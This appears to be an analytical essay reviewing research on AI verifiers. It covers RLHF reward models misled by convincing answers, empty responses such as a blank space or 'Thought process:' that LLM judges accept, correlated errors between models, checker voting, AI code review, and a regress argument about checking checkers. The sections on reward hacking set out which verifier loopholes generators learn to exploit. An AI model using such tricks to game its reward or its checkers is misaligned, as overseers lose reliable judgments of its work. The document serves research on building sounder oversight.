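Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since criticized the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the passage task never saw the passage. The generator saw only a short opening section of it, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened texts lacked the information needed to answer. The generator could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and could raise its reward mainly by sounding convincing. The programming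 result has a milder version of this flaw, because the training cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three training experiments with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full text to both the generator and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute all the original reward hacking to the missing text. But when they kept the newer model and cut the text short again, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompt seems to have mattered too. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues argue, in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that their design is realistic because many companies cut long texts during training and people with little time can't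 check a long source either.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It also makes the experiment more relevant to a check before release, because a verifier that receives only a draft, like those reward models, can judge how convincing the draft is but often has no way to tell whether it is true.

### Answers with nothing in them

Some verifiers accept an answer that contains no argument. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The generator's answers had shrunk to phrases such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", and the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had been given the right answer for comparison.

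The researchers then tried ten empty responses, including a colon and a blank space, on a range of verifiers. They gave each verifier a question, the right answer and an empty response, and asked it to decide whether the response was correct. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical.

| Verifier | Empty answers accepted on average | Highest rate for one answer on one collection |
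|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained to resist empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The answer Claude wrongly passed most often was a single blank space. Qwen2.5-72B was far easier to fool than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, yet on ordinary answers it agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. A developer who had calibrated it on ordinary drafts would therefore have had no reason to suspect a problem.

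Hiding the question from the verifier helped a lot in mathematics. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of wrong approvals fell from 87.6% to zero. One possible explanation is that a large model solves the question itself and, when its own result matches the right answer, approves the response without checking it closely. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the verifier often needs the question to make sense of the answer.

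Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues labelled the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. The retrained model almost never accepted the empty answers, including symbols that were not among the new examples, and still agreed well with people on ordinary answers.

Newer verifiers also resist these tricks better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven verifiers with 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, was vulnerable to essentially one kind. xVerify, a small specialized verifier, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems.

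One loophole may be enough for a generator in training, but only if the generator stumbles on it. Lyu and colleagues therefore estimate how many rewards a trick will earn at the start of training, which they call its exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the verifier accepts.

Suppose a generator writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them use a trick that fools the verifier 60% of the time, the trick is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that fools the verifier 90% of the time but appears in only 0.2% of answers is rewarded about once every two steps. The generator should learn the more common trick first, even though the rarer one is more likely to fool the verifier each time it is used.

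In the main experiment, the generator learned to exploit the verifier in 12 of 36 training runs. In all 12, the trick it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the verifier accepted most often. A more accurate verifier wasn't necessarily safer. One model retrained as a verifier was right on 97.9% of ordinary cases, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But the retrained model accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the generator exploited the retrained model in all three runs and the original in only one.

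The researchers had planted the tricks in the generator's earlier training. When they didn't, the generator used the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and no exploitation followed. But Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed even though no tricks had been planted, so the rarity of such tricks is not a reliable protection.

A comprehension test would catch all of these empty answers, because a reader model can't tell from "Thought process:" whether a fix covers refunds. A fuller draft that looks reassuring is more dangerous. If a report has a section headed "Verification", a reader model may well answer that someone tested the fix, even if the section lists no tests.

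### A model that checks its own work

The checker most likely to repeat a generator's mistakes is the generator itself. Many researchers nevertheless expected models to improve their answers by criticizing them, since checking is often easier than solving. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested this on a 2023 version of GPT-4 with four puzzles:

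- Game of 24: combine four numbers to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match.
- Blocksworld: plan a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given order.
- Mystery Blocksworld: solve the same kind of puzzle with the names disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 found a fault, it was shown the criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a comparison test, a program that always judged correctly replaced GPT-4's check.

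| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 checking | Solved with the program checking | GPT-4's false alarms | GPT-4's false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four puzzles, and much of the drop came from rejecting correct solutions. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, and in the full loop it replaced good solutions with worse ones.

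A low false-pass rate doesn't guarantee that most approved outputs are good. In graph colouring, GPT-4 approved only 6.5% of the incorrect solutions, but it also approved only 4.2% of the correct ones. If it checked 100 first attempts, 16 of them correct, it would approve about six at these rates, and on average fewer than one of those would be correct.

The program's advantage came from its accuracy rather than its advice. When GPT-4 received no feedback but had up to 15 fresh attempts to produce an answer the program approved, it solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the four types of puzzle, about as many as it solved with feedback.

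GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its trouble with small puzzles is a poor guide to what a 2026 model can check. But more recently, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, although the question contains no new information. The paper suggests that training on human approval teaches models to treat such a question as a hint that they were wrong. If so, a changed answer is weak evidence of a mistake in the original.

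### Mistakes that different models share

A developer can avoid having a model check itself by choosing another model, but this only helps if the two models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap, using two public collections of multiple-choice results: HELM, which covered 71 models, and a Hugging Face leaderboard, which covered 349. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

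When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

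Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would make even unrelated models agree. But that would not easily explain why models overlapped more when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. A wrong answer earned credit whenever the grading model had made the same mistake, so each grading model overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated stronger models because it marked them down whenever they were right and it was wrong. A small verifier that checks a strong generator could therefore reject correct answers to questions that the verifier would get wrong.

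Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested verifiers on written answers. Nine models judged answers by 39 models to questions from 14 subjects, with no answer key. The researchers separately measured how similar each pair of models was, using multiple-choice versions of the questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

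Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88% of the questions, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. The researchers' version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

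Verifiers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that could reflect accuracy, since good models resemble other good models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues accounted for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

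The researchers also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. These findings are correlations, and both studies measured shared errors on multiple-choice questions. Nobody has measured as carefully how much errors overlap in reports on finished work, or among the strongest models of 2026. If the trend has continued, better models make fewer mistakes, but another model is less likely to detect those that remain.

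### Whether more checkers help

If one checker misses a flaw, another may catch it. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, propose a scheme based on this idea:

1. A generator writes an output.
2. Several identical copies of a checker judge it separately. Their replies vary because language models choose their words partly at random.
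3. If enough copies approve, the system releases the output.
4. Otherwise the generator writes a new one and the vote begins again.

The scheme was tested on two failures. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 revealed a secret password in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers voting, 15.6% of 1,000 released outputs were bad for the mathematics problem, and 3.2% were bad for the password.

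A short calculation explains the improvement. Let *b* be the share of the generator's outputs that are bad, *p*ᵦ the chance that a bad output gets enough votes, and *p*₉ the chance that a good one does. Then

failure rate = *b* *p*ᵦ / (*b* *p*ᵦ + (1 − *b*) *p*₉).

In the mathematics test, a single checker approved 20.6% of bad answers and 72.9% of good ones. If an answer needs three of six votes to pass, a bad one passes 10.7% of the time and a good one 95.1% of the time. The predicted failure rate is (0.62 × 0.107) / (0.62 × 0.107 + 0.38 × 0.951), or 15.5%, almost exactly the observed rate. The paper gives the threshold as four votes, but its formula predicts 3.7% for that threshold, so the published results seem to come from a threshold of three.

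Using more checkers and a suitable threshold widens the gap between good and bad outputs. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending rises. They estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 41 to 160 times as much as an unchecked output, depending on the task and the estimation method.

The proof assumes that the output most likely to win a checker's approval is safe. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when a generator can write a vast number of different outputs. They based their estimates on 100 outputs for one task and 50 for the other. Suppose that one mathematics answer in 10,000 is wrong but convinces every checker. A sample of 100 would miss such answers 99% of the time. Voting among identical checkers averages out random lapses but can't correct a mistake they all make every time. With 38% of the answers correct,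 the failure rate could therefore never fall much below one in 3,800, however many checkers voted.

Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of flaws, and the system holds back a draft if any of them objects. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

If 10% of flaws are invisible to all three checkers and each checker still misses 20% overall, each must miss one in nine of the remaining flaws. If they miss those independently, the share of flaws that gets past all three is 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%. That is almost 13 times the 0.8% that would get through if all their misses were independent.

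| Number of checkers | Flaws that get through if misses are independent | Flaws that get through if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

When checkers miss some of the same flaws, the second checker provides nearly all the benefit that extra checkers can. More checkers also raise more false alarms. If three checkers each wrongly object to 5% of good drafts, independently of one another, together they will hold back about 14%. Requiring a majority to object would reduce the false alarms but let through 10.4% of flaws, even if all misses were independent.

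Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring shows a similar effect with real models. Each of 20 simulated firms picked one of several language models at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. Shared error doesn't explain the whole difference, because some firms drew the same model and some applicants may really have been unsuitable. But the 20 rankings were clearly equivalent to far fewer than 20 independent ones.

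Majority voting did not reliably stop verifiers from passing empty answers. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, the average share of empty answers it passed rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The share for Qwen2.5-72B fell, but only from 66.8% to 50.9%.

A developer can estimate how much the checkers' misses overlap by planting known flaws in drafts and counting how many get past every checker. If there are 1,000 planted flaws and three checkers each miss 200, about eight should get past all three if their misses are independent. If 100 do, a fourth checker of the same sort would be a waste of money. But planted flaws may be easier to see than natural ones, so the real overlap could be greater.

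### What makes checkers' mistakes less alike

Switching to another developer's model is easy but may not help much. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Most of the agreement was also present between models from different developers, perhaps because developers train on much of the same text. Goel and colleagues found early signs that even a model with a different internal design may not add much diversity.

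Changing a verifier's training data can remove a particular weakness, as the 20,000 opening sentences did for empty answers. But Zhao and colleagues already knew what the verifier should reject. It is harder to write training examples for a weakness nobody has noticed.

Checking with tools is a bigger change, because a program that follows fixed rules doesn't depend on a language model's judgment of what is plausible. The program in Stechly and colleagues' study improved results on all four puzzles. For the shop, the equivalent would be a test that sends the same payment request twice and counts the charges. The test still has to cover the right case, and the generator should not write it. If the generator makes the mistake of treating a repeated request as keeping its order number, that mistake will probably appear in both the software and the test.

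Giving the checker different information from the generator can also help, even when both are the same model. In Watts and Sokol's mathematics test, the checkers saw the problem and the final answer but not the user's insistence on a wrong answer. That pressure had caused most of the generator's mistakes but could not influence the checkers directly. The checkers still approved about a fifth of the bad answers, so they had weaknesses of their own.

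A developer can therefore withhold from a verifier whatever might have misled the generator, and give the verifier evidence that could contradict the draft. A single verifier with the generator's command log could catch the false claim about the forty tests, even if three verifiers that read only the shop's report all accepted it.

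## Checks that run before release in working systems

Developers already use second models to check a great deal of work before anyone relies on it, mostly code. A programmer or coding model submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague usually has to approve before it becomes part of the main program. A second model now often reads the change too. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer examined every pull request inside the company and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 a day from outside it. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot carries out more than one in five code reviews on the site.

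These systems are verifiers, not reader models, but they provide the best available evidence of how people respond to a checker in daily work.

### What code reviewers flag and what developers do about it

The reviewing model usually posts comments beside the lines it flags. The author can fix the problem, dispute the comment or ignore it, and a person normally decides whether to approve the change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search for bugs, check the findings and rank them by severity, but leave approval to people. At Cloudflare, a developer can override the reviewer and force an approval, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026).

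| Reviewer | How often it comments | How people responded | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | On 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model | Authors changed the code after 52.7% of comments | Not given |
| Anthropic's Code Review | On 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 | Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings incorrect | About 20 minutes and $15–25 |
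| GitHub's Copilot reviewer | In 71% of reviews | Positive feedback rose by 6% after a change to a stronger model | The same change made reviews 16% slower |
| Cloudflare's reviewer | About 1.2 findings per review | Developers overrode it on 0.6% of changes | Median of 3 minutes 39 seconds and $0.98 |

The companies measured different things, so the table can't show which reviewer is best. Anthropic's figure is not a false-alarm rate, because an engineer who ignores a doubtful finding may never mark it incorrect. OpenAI's figure may understate how many comments were right, because an author can agree with a comment but decide the fix isn't worth the trouble.

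*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on open-source projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reports an estimated resolution rate near 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against written guidelines.

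Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 112 of them the developer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the comment was wrong. But in 114 the developer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved. Someone can also close a discussion without fixing the fault. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a rule that counts a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. When the fault remained, the rule still counted it as fixed in 72.9% of cases. The examples were artificial, so they don't show how often this happens in real projects.

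Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high expected benefit:

benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct warning saves an hour, checking a warning takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. Posting the warning saves time on average if it has more than about a 23% chance of being right. If a correct comment would save only 12 minutes, it needs more than about an 88% chance. A reviewer can therefore be accurate enough to warn about serious bugs, such as double payments, but not to comment on minor issues, such as variable names.

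With better information, a checking model can find more problems and also raise fewer false alarms. GPT-5 did both for critical problems in code when OpenAI let it read the whole code base and run programs, compared with when it saw only the changed lines.

The OpenAI figures may also be a sign of correlated errors, since the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Code changes followed 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests that Codex had written alone, compared with 53% on those written by people. When the researchers reduced the reviewer's computing budget, its ability to find known problems fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The two kinds of code may differ in other ways, and Trębacz and colleagues judge that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But the budget test included only problems that people had already identified, so it could not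 reveal faults that everyone had missed.

It is less clear whether these reviewers reduce the total burden on people. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

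The survey also shows that a checker's own output can be hard to read. 53% of respondents said AI comments were too long or complex at least half the time, and 54% said the comments missed important problems at least that often. 79% said they used AI to understand a change or guide their review, but nobody tests whether the author's explanation was clear enough without AI help.

### When most flags are wrong

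Even a fairly accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms if the fault it looks for is uncommon. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 reports, of which 50 are unclear. A reader model catches 40 of these (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%), so only about 30% of its 135 flags are right. The check is still useful, because only 10 of the 865 reports that pass are unclear, or 1.2%, compared with 5% before the check.

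The share of correct flags depends on the generator as well as the checker:

| Unclear reports per 1,000 | Clear reports wrongly flagged | Total flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 240 | 160 (67%) |
| 50 | 10% | 135 | 40 (30%) |
| 10 | 10% | 107 | 8 (7%) |
| 50 | 2% | 59 | 40 (68%) |

If the generator improves until only 10 reports in 1,000 are unclear, the same reader model will be wrong about 93% of the reports it flags. People may then start to ignore its flags, even though its accuracy on clear and unclear reports hasn't changed.

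How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged report. If a person spends five minutes on each of the 135 flagged reports, the reviews take just over 11 hours, or about 17 minutes for each unclear report found. Rewriting them automatically takes much less time, but most of the reports it changes were already clear.

Filters on a model's answers or actions often look for even rarer faults. A chatbot's filter may block a flagged answer, so a false alarm leaves the user without one. At OpenAI, a second model approves or denies actions that a coding agent wants to take outside its restricted environment. OpenAI found that this model approved 99.1% of those actions in a sample from March 2026. The approval rate is good evidence that the filter rarely interrupts people, but weak evidence of how many dangerous actions it stops. OpenAI tested how well it stops them partly on synthetic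 cases, because the company's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

### Rewrites that change the meaning

Systems that simplify text already combine a check with automatic rewriting. In a 2025 contest, researchers had to rewrite 100 English passages for learners at two levels of the European scale of language ability, A2 (elementary) and B1 (intermediate), without changing the meaning. Two entries used one program to estimate reading level and another to compare the rewrite's meaning with the original's.

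*Know-AI at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o writes a simpler version of a text. The system accepts the new version if its estimated reading level is at or below the target and its similarity in meaning to the original is above 0.7. Otherwise GPT-4o tries again, up to five attempts in total. If none reaches the target level, the system returns an error.

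When a readability formula estimated the level of the rewrites, 38% matched the target level exactly, compared with 57% when a trained classifier estimated it. However, each percentage seems to come from the same program that guided the rewriting. On the contest's official measure of distance from the target level, where lower is better, the formula version scored 0.66 and the classifier version 0.70. The classifier's apparent advantage may therefore come largely from using each program to evaluate the rewrites it had guided.

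Vajjala (2025), in *OneNRC@TSAR2025 Shared Task*, tried a similar loop with and without the meaning check. In her results for two of the models, both scores have a maximum of 1:

| Model | Checks available | Match with target level | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 0.56 | 0.818 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reading level | 0.79 | 0.795 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reading level and meaning | 0.80 | 0.794 |
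| Gemini-2.5-Flash | None | 0.65 | 0.770 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Reading level | 0.95 | 0.769 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Reading level and meaning | 0.92 | 0.775 |

The reading-level check made a large difference, but adding the meaning check made almost none. Vajjala sees a trade-off between reaching the right level and preserving the meaning, although Gemini's output lost very little similarity to the original. The contest's best entry had no error in reading level and a similarity of 0.90, so the trade-off may be avoidable. But the organizers gave contestants a tool for predicting the level, and the perfect reading-level score might partly reflect rewriting to satisfy such a tool.

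One passage described a small moon orbiting its "800-metre mother", meaning the larger asteroid. GPT-OSS-20B called that asteroid the moon's "larger sister". A similarity score for a whole passage is poorly suited to catching this mistake, because nearly everything else stays the same. In the shop's report, "the test has not run" and "the test has run" also differ by one word.

A reader model could catch the missing "not" if it were asked whether the test ran. The system should therefore repeat every question after each rewrite, including those the reader model has already answered correctly.

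Suppose that rewriting repairs three-quarters of the unclear reports that the reader model catches, but introduces a false statement into 2% of the reports it alters. In the example with 135 flags, it would repair 30 reports and add a false statement to about three, two of which had been clear. If the shop owner read in one of those three that an untested payment fix was safe, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit of the 30 repairs.

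### Teams of agents that review one another

Some developers have several agents divide up a job and criticize one another's work before anyone sees the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of Claude models working this way were as careful about safety as a single agent. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The safety score was the share of cases the program caught. In another task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation.

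Each team had a manager and eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent on sepsis. With Sonnet 4.6, the team scored about one point lower. But on the recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points, so a model's ability did not predict how well its teams would do.

The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each coder's part before the coder could finish. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and the manager as reviewer, and repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap.

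The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file, whereas a reviewer approved or rejected one part. The researchers estimated how much several changes improved the safety score over that of an ordinary team, across all five models:

| Change | Gain on sepsis (percentage points) | Gain on recommender (percentage points) |
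|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program or to fix a harmful result when they found one. This explanation is well supported only on the sepsis task, where differences in testing, finding and fixing harm accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. On the recommender task, they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant, and the safety lead alone hardly helped.

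The study used only Claude models and measured safety choices, not clarity. A similar problem could still arise if several reader models each checked one section of a long report. Every section might pass even though the shop owner couldn't learn from any of them whether to switch on the fix. A developer could make one checker responsible for the whole report and let it hold back the release, though nobody has tested whether this improves comprehension.

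### Cost and delay

A reader model needs much less computation than a code reviewer that explores a whole code base. Reading 1,000 reports of 3,000 tokens each would cost 66 cents at 22 cents per million input tokens, the price that Clark and colleagues paid for GPT-5.6 Luna. The answers, marking and rewrites would add to the cost, and the system has to check each rewrite too. Repeat checks are also common in code review. Cloudflare ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 changes in 30 days, or about 2.7 reviews per change.

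Anthropic's more thorough reviews cost far more, and InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers questioned whether $15–25 and a 20-minute wait would be practical for teams with many changes. Human reviewers usually take much longer. The software company Atlassian found that its engineers had been waiting 18 hours on average for the first comment on a change, and Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait there was often several hours. But a person waiting for a chatbot's answer would notice a delay of even a few seconds, so a comprehension check suits long reports better than conversation.

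The developer also has to decide what to do with a report that keeps failing the check. Returning an error, as Wu and colleagues' system did, makes sense for a simplified passage when the reader still has the original. But the shop owner has nothing else to read, so it would probably be better to release the report with a warning that includes the question the reader model could not answer.

### The trial that nobody has run

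Field data on code review cover what developers did with a checker's comments, but no published field study seems to have tested whether a comprehension check helps users understand the text they receive.

Oversight of AI companies has a similar gap. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no published scheme for overseeing leading AI developers that makes further work depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. They propose testing this understanding directly by having independent auditors question those people, who would have to answer without help from AI. Development of a project would stop if those responsible for it failed.

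A trial of a reader model could use a similar test to measure its success:

1. Assign finished reports at random to three groups. Release the first group unchanged, rewrite every report in the second, and use the reader model in the third to decide which reports to rewrite.
2. Run the reader model on the original drafts in the first two groups as well, but hide its verdicts. In the first group, comparing these verdicts with people's answers will reveal its false passes and false alarms.
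3. Have people who have not seen the drafts write questions from the record of what the generator did. Keep these questions separate from the ones the reader model uses.
4. Ask the person who has to act on each report to answer the questions and choose what to do next.
5. Have engineers who don't know the groups compare the released reports with the record and look for false statements.
6. Measure the total time from the end of the job to the person's decision, including any delay from the check.

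The second group is important because rewriting alone might help. If its readers do as well as those in the third group, the reader model adds nothing, except that it may prevent some unnecessary rewrites.

In the example with 50 unclear reports, checking and rewriting would reduce the share of unclear reports from 5% to 2%. A comparison would need about 600 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need more if the same few people read many of the reports, or if the difference between the second and third groups were smaller.

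At first, readers should not know which reports the model has checked. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee, and readers could treat a passed comprehension check the same way. The researchers could test this later by telling a random half of the readers that their reports had passed. If those readers answered fewer questions correctly than the others, being told had probably made them read less carefully.

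## The argument that every checker needs a checker

A trial of a reader model would depend on the engineers who look for false statements in the reports, and they may make mistakes too. Finding out how often they are wrong would require someone to check their work, and that person's work would need checking as well. If every checker needs another checker, it seems that no checker's verdict is worth anything.

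### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. A verdict deserves trust only if someone has verified the checker that gave it.
2. Verifying a checker takes a trustworthy verdict from some checker, which may be a person, a program or a model.
3. A checker can't help to verify itself, either directly or through a circle of other checkers.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of verifications.

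It follows that no verdict deserves trust. Suppose a reader model passes the shop's report and its verdict deserves trust. Someone must then have verified the reader model, perhaps by comparing it with a panel of shop owners. But the panel's verdict deserves trust only if someone has verified the panel, and so on. Premise 3 rules out returning to the reader model, and premise 4 rules out continuing forever. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Using a better model doesn't avoid the conclusion, because the argument applies equally to a checker that has never made a mistake.

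The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made this regress central to his work on verifiers. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, credits him with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for a limit on advanced AI. Yampolskiy counts mathematicians, research communities, proof-checking programs and AI systems as verifiers, each of which needs verifying in turn. The last verifier is usually a single person, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. In his view, more checking brings the probability of being right closer to 100% but never all the way there.

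Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a different argument for the regress. An evaluator can certify only the distinctions it can draw. Finding the distinctions it misses requires a sharper evaluator, which has its own limits. Mahran concludes that the regress has "no privileged end point", whether the evaluators are people or models.

### The sceptics' three ways out

The classic version of the argument is in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, by Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of the second or third century. He asks what supports a claim, then what supports that support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that the answers must continue without end, return to the original claim, or stop at something that has no support.

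| Way out | Sextus's objection | Version with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Endless chain | The argument has no starting point | A second model judges the first, a third judges the second, and so on |
| Circle | Each claim needs the other's support before it can give any | Two models vouch for each other |
| Unsupported stop | An opponent can assume the opposite with equal right | A developer declares one model trustworthy and looks no further |

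In practice, chains of checkers are short. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers matched the correct ones. To rule out systematic errors by a single judge, two judges from other model families repeated part of the work. This is a sensible precaution, but a sceptic would ask who checked the two new judges.

*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes something closer to a circle. Suppose a model has to find a particular number in a table in each of a million badly scanned documents. Checking an answer means finding the table and reading the number again, so a second model has to do the same job as the first. The article calls this design circular and suggests that the second model adds little credibility. Its objection is really that the second model is no better supported than the first, which isn't circular in Sextus's sense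 because the second reading doesn't rest on the first.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing a model's judgments with people's from time to time. If nobody checks those people, the chain of checkers ends with judgments that have not been checked.

Sextus recommended suspending judgment about the claim in question rather than concluding that it was false, and even suspending judgment may be more than the argument supports. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone argues that the world will end tomorrow because Nostradamus said so. A listener can reject this terrible argument without suspending judgment about whether the world will end tomorrow. Likewise, a developer who distrusts a reader model's verdict may still know from experience that most of the generator's reports are clear. At most, the regress could show that the verdict adds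 nothing to that knowledge. The developer also can't suspend judgment in practice, because they must either release the report or withhold it.

### Stopping at a foundation

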